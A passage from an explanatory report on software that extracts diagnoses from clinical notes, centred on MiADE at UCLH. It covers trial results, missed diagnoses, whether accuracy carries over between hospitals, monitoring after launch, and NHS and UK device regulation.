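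The trial found no benefit for inpatients. McErlean and colleagues measured the share of diagnoses coded by the hospital for billing that also had a matching entry on the problem list. This share fell from 8.9% (113 of 1,263) to 5.1% (170 of 3,336). MiADE is unlikely to have caused the fall, because few inpatient staff used it.

The time savings are also uncertain. In a test with simulated notes, five doctors took an average of 132 seconds to enter ten diagnoses in the usual way and 14 seconds with MiADE. The notes used the exact wording of SNOMED CT terms, so this was the largest saving the team could expect. In real clinics, some clinicians felt that MiADE made documentation take longer.

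Nobody reported a safety incident related to MiADE during the study. This is reassuring but weak evidence. Even if staff had noticed and reported every harmful entry, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 170 accepted suggestions, by the rule of three. A missing diagnosis is also much harder to trace to the program than a false one.

### Does a clinician's review make errors harmless?

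Jiang-Kells and colleagues accept that MiADE will get some diagnoses wrong and miss others. They consider these errors unlikely to cause safety problems because a clinician reviews the suggestions before they enter the record. This argument is good for false suggestions, provided that clinicians read them, but much weaker for missed diagnoses, because the screen doesn't show diagnoses the program missed.

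Clinicians who review only the visits flagged by a search can remove false positives, but they can't recover missed cases. *The identification of primary care consultation visits for otitis media* (Grant, van Arragon and colleagues, 2026) describes a word search that picks out New Zealand GP visits for ear infections, for clinicians to review. It flagged 1,213 of 10,034 visits, including 412 false positives, and missed 116 of the 917 ear infection visits. Even if the reviewers made no mistakes, the sensitivity of the whole process would be only 87%. It would probably be lower on new notes, because the team tested the search on the same notes they had used to write it.

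#### The clinician can add what is missing

MiADE's defenders can reply that its reviewer has just written the note, sees the full text beside the suggestions and can add anything that is missing. If clinicians accept every correct suggestion, the share of diagnoses that reach the list is

s + (1 − s) × a,

where s is the share that the program suggests and a is the share of the omitted ones that the clinician adds. With s at 75% and a at 40%, 85% of diagnoses reach the list. If the clinician adds nothing, 75% do.

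Whether a program improves the diagnosis list depends on how many diagnoses the clinician would have entered without it. If the clinician would have entered only half, a program that suggests 75% makes the list more complete even if nobody adds the rest. If the clinician would have entered 90%, the same program makes the list less complete unless the clinician adds at least 60% of the diagnoses it omits.

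#### How often clinicians notice omissions

The inpatient results suggest that clinicians often leave diagnoses they know about off problem lists. The lists lacked more than nine tenths of the billed diagnoses both before and after the launch, even though billing staff normally work from what clinicians have written. In McErlean and colleagues' survey, 18 of 39 clinicians always or usually used problem lists in outpatient clinics, but only 10 of 40 did on ward rounds. Many did not see structured entry as a core part of their job.

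Even people looking for omissions overlook some. In the multiple sclerosis study described earlier, the student and the neurologist each missed about a fifth of the features, although finding them was their only task.

None of this shows how often clinicians notice that a list of suggestions is incomplete. The MiADE trial could not measure this because the program doesn't keep the text it has analysed. To test it directly, researchers could remove a correct diagnosis from the suggestions and count how many clinicians add it. Comparing these clinicians with others who see no suggestions would show whether the tool discourages manual entry.

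On the positive side, some clinicians who normally recorded only conditions in their own specialty told McErlean and colleagues that MiADE had prompted them to add others. But several wanted more automation, and only one described reviewing the suggestions as an important safeguard.

#### When nobody can supply the missing diagnosis

The reply fails completely if a hospital runs the program unattended over old notes. The clinicians who wrote the notes are not there to add missing diagnoses, so a is zero. A later reviewer who sees only the extracted diagnoses can remove false ones but can't find the missing ones without reading the notes.

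The same problem arises when the reviewer is not the author. *Deploying an AI-Based Social Needs Extraction Engine* (Raths, 2026) describes a program at a San Francisco hospital that searches records for 22 kinds of social and behavioural needs. Social workers review its assessments before any recommendation reaches a patient. To find a need the program missed, a social worker would have to read the record or ask the patient.

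Omissions also matter more when other people or programs rely on the list. A pharmacist may take the absence of kidney disease from a problem list as evidence that the patient doesn't have it, and an alert that depends on the list won't appear. At UCLH, clinicians distrusted the lists and read the notes instead, which takes time but protects patients from gaps. If a program made the lists look complete, staff might stop reading the notes, and the remaining gaps would do more harm. The record system should therefore show which notes the program has processed, so that users don't assume a patient lacks a condition just because the program didn't find it.

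### Why accuracy does not carry over between hospitals

A program's accuracy depends on how local clinicians write. The MiADE team trained its program on 800,000 UCLH notes, added common synonyms by hand and wrote text patterns for section headings. A hospital whose doctors use other headings, or none, would get few suggestions until it changed those patterns.

Accuracy can also differ between types of note within one hospital. The team measured MiADE's accuracy on discharge summaries, but 429 of the 501 suggestions that clinicians accepted came from outpatient clinics. The published accuracy may therefore not apply to most of MiADE's use.

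Abbreviations cause similar problems. In the New Zealand ear infection study, "ROM" could mean "right otitis media" (an infection of the right middle ear) or "range of movement". Grant and colleagues tested their search on notes from 20 New Zealand practices and cite another program that found only 58% of ear infection visits in notes from ten Wellington practices. Because the programs were different, comparing their results doesn't show how much accuracy either would lose at other practices. Grant and colleagues advise piloting their method on local records before adopting it.

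#### Rheumatoid arthritis at three American institutions

*Portability of an algorithm to identify rheumatoid arthritis in electronic health records* (2012) is an early test of whether a program built in one hospital system works in others. Researchers took a statistical model from Partners HealthCare in Boston, which combined codes with information from notes, and applied it at Northwestern and Vanderbilt universities. They measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it. It was 97% in Boston, 92% at Northwestern and 95% at Vanderbilt.

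The researchers concluded that the model was portable, but at a specificity of 97%, the original model had an average sensitivity of only 65%. Retraining it on local data raised this to 72%. For every 1,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, the original model would miss 350 and the retrained one 280. A hospital that looked only at the area under the curve would not notice this difference.

The study also tested only whether the model that classified the patients could be transferred. Each institution extracted the information from its own notes, using its own vocabulary and one of two text-processing systems. Word lists and context rules may lose more accuracy when transferred, as those of VTExt, a program that detects blood clots, did outside Boston.

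A model that recognised only ICD-9 codes would find fewer and fewer new patients once hospitals had switched to ICD-10. eMERGE, an American research network that links health records with genetic data, therefore updated the arthritis model to include both sets of codes. *Impact of Diverse Data Sources on Computational Phenotyping* reports a sensitivity of 87% for the updated version, compared with 65% for the earlier one, and an area under the curve of 95% for both. The two versions may not have been tested on equally difficult patients, so the new codes may explain only part of the gain in sensitivity.

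The eMERGE developers trained the model on patients who already had at least one code for rheumatoid arthritis. The model was therefore not designed to classify patients whose diagnosis appears only in free text. A hospital that wants to find uncoded cases needs to check a published program for such restrictions before adopting it.

#### Testing locally

LLMs don't depend on a local word list, but they still need local tests. *A framework for evaluating performance of LLM-based extraction* (Seidl-Rathkopf, Schwarz and Viani, 2025) applied the first part of Flatiron Health's VALID framework separately in the UK and Germany. In each country, two experts independently extracted data from patient records, and the researchers used the results to judge the LLM. The researchers have left the other two parts of the framework for future work.

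Before clinicians start using a program, a hospital can test it safely by running it on current notes without showing them the output. Staff then compare the output with hand labels for a sample that covers every department and type of note for which the hospital will use the program. The test should use the same settings as the live version, which MiADE's accuracy test did not.

The hospital should also decide before testing what sensitivity and positive predictive value it needs for each use. Otherwise it may be tempted to accept whatever results it gets.

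### Monitoring after launch

Accuracy can fall even if the program stays the same, for example when a clinic redesigns its template or new doctors use their own abbreviations. A missed diagnosis rarely leads to a complaint, so the hospital has to check for these errors.

#### Tracking case counts

The easiest check is to count how many cases the program finds each month. Suppose it normally finds 200 new cases of a disease. If cases occur independently, chance will typically move the count up or down by about 14, the square root of 200. A fall three times that size, to below about 158, would be a strong warning.

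A local failure may not show up in the total. If one of ten clinics adopts a template that the program can't read, and that clinic normally contributes 20 of the 200 cases, the total falls only to 180, which is within the usual variation. The clinic's own count falls from 20 to zero, which would almost never happen by chance. The hospital should therefore track counts separately for each clinic and type of document. Holidays and seasonal illness make real counts vary more than this example assumes, so it's better to base the warning limits on past data.

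Counts of extracted diagnoses can't show which cases the program has missed from the start, and new false positives can offset new misses in the total. It also helps to track how many notes reach the program, how many contain a heading it recognises and how many produce no output.

The acceptance rate can be misleading on its own. MiADE's rate more than tripled when the team stopped it from suggesting diagnoses found in prose, but the program then offered clinicians fewer diagnoses. A hospital that tracked only this rate would have recorded a large improvement and overlooked the drop in diagnoses offered.

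#### Rechecking unflagged notes

To monitor missed cases, a hospital might check 100 random unflagged notes a month. If one month's sample contains no missed cases, the rule of three implies that up to 3% of unflagged notes could still contain one. After 12 such months, this limit falls to 0.25%, provided the program's accuracy has not changed. Monthly checks would therefore take longer to detect a small failure than a large one.

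For these checks, the hospital has to know what the program produced for each note. McErlean and colleagues could not measure MiADE's accuracy during the trial because the system had not kept the text. They plan to validate future versions on new sets of anonymised notes. A hospital could instead store each note's identifier with the program's output and version number, and let authorised staff retrieve the note from the record system.

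#### Retesting after a change

Some changes call for a new test straight away.

| Change | What can go wrong | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New template or heading | The program skips a section or misreads tick boxes | Recent notes that use the new template |
| New release of a terminology | Registers and alerts look for codes that have changed | Every code they depend on |
| New model, prompt or rule | The program finds some new cases and loses others | Old and new versions on the same records |
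| New department or type of note | The program meets unfamiliar abbreviations | Hand-labelled notes from that department |

Terminologies change even when a hospital does nothing. The MiADE team built its list of problems from the May 2022 release of the UK version of SNOMED CT, and the program went live in February 2024. A list built from an older release lacks any concept added since then.

Staff can compare two versions of a program by reading only the records on which the versions differ. Suppose they disagree about 40 of 1,000 patients. The old version alone flags 22, of whom 20 have the condition, and the new version alone flags 18, of whom 12 have it. The new version therefore finds 8 fewer cases and produces 4 more false positives. Reading the other 960 records would not change this result, because the versions gave the same answer there, but staff would need to read them to measure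 either version's sensitivity.

#### Rollback

The hospital should keep the old version ready to run in case a new one does worse. It should also decide in advance what result would trigger a return to the old version and name the person who can order it.

After restoring the software, the hospital still has to correct the data. Staff must be able to find every entry that the faulty version created so that they can remove false diagnoses, which means each entry needs a link to its source note and to the program version. The hospital also has to run the restored version over all the notes from the affected period to recover missed diagnoses. If the program supplies a recall register, staff then have to send any overdue invitations to patients.

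Switching off an extraction program is easier for some uses than for others. MiADE's users can go back to entering diagnoses by hand, but a register that depends entirely on extracted diagnoses will stop gaining new patients unless the hospital has another way to find them.

### NHS safety standards

Two clinical safety standards apply to health software in England, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use the software. UCLH helped to build MiADE and also deployed it, and the team followed both standards in its safety case.

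NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that software manufacturers must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. Organisations that use the software must assess and manage the risks of introducing it. For a program that extracts diagnoses, the manufacturer might record the risk that the program misses unfamiliar abbreviations, while the hospital would assess the consequences of relying on it for a recall register.

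Manufacturers have to produce a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log. According to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, the log should track each hazard from discovery through to monitoring and show when entries have changed. The log is therefore a suitable place to record the results of repeated checks for missed diagnoses.

Both standards were last updated in 2018. NHS bodies must "have regard to" them, which generally means that they must consider the standards and need a good reason to depart from them. Changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 created a stronger duty to comply and made it possible to extend that duty to IT suppliers. NHS England expects to use these powers when it revises the standards, but the 2018 versions still carry the weaker duty. However, NHS England's guide for developers, *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*,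 describes compliance as legally required, so suppliers should treat it as a condition of selling to the NHS.

NHS England acknowledges that the 2018 versions of the standards do not deal adequately with the risks of AI. The focus groups it held in 2025 wanted stronger requirements for monitoring after launch. Its consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*. For now, a hospital that follows the standards has to design much of its own monitoring for a program like MiADE.

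### Medical device rules

Software may also be a medical device, depending on what its manufacturer intends it to do. A program that only prepares data for research is usually not a device, but one intended to help diagnose, monitor or treat individual patients may be. A manufacturer therefore has to reassess a research program if it starts to offer it for alerts or recalling patients. According to NHS England, a device manufacturer that already follows ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, must still follow DCB0129 where it applies.

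In Great Britain, the main rules are the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, as amended. According to RegDesk, a company that sells regulatory software, manufacturers have faced stricter requirements for monitoring their devices on the market since June 2025. They now need a monitoring plan, and manufacturers of some higher-risk devices must also write regular safety reports. For extraction software, the plan should include a search for missed diagnoses, because user complaints will mostly concern false ones.

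The rules for putting a device on the market are changing too. The MHRA, which regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK, published draft amendments on 8 May 2026 (MHRA, 2026). *Implementation of the future regulations* lists the planned changes, which include new risk classes for several types of device, unique device identifiers and faster access for devices that comparable foreign regulators have approved. Hogan Lovells' *UK Medical Devices Reform* describes the draft as close to the current EU rules.

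A national commission on AI in healthcare published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. It found that AI products may "perform differently in different settings" and that current approaches mostly suit products that change less, as quoted in HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. Its main conclusion, according to MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026), is that regulation should cover a product's whole life and the system around it.

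The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, as MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) records. Acceptance alone does not create new legal duties. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) reports that, on the same day, the MHRA invited applications for the next phase of AI Airlock, its programme for testing how to regulate AI devices. This phase will focus on monitoring the devices after they reach the market.
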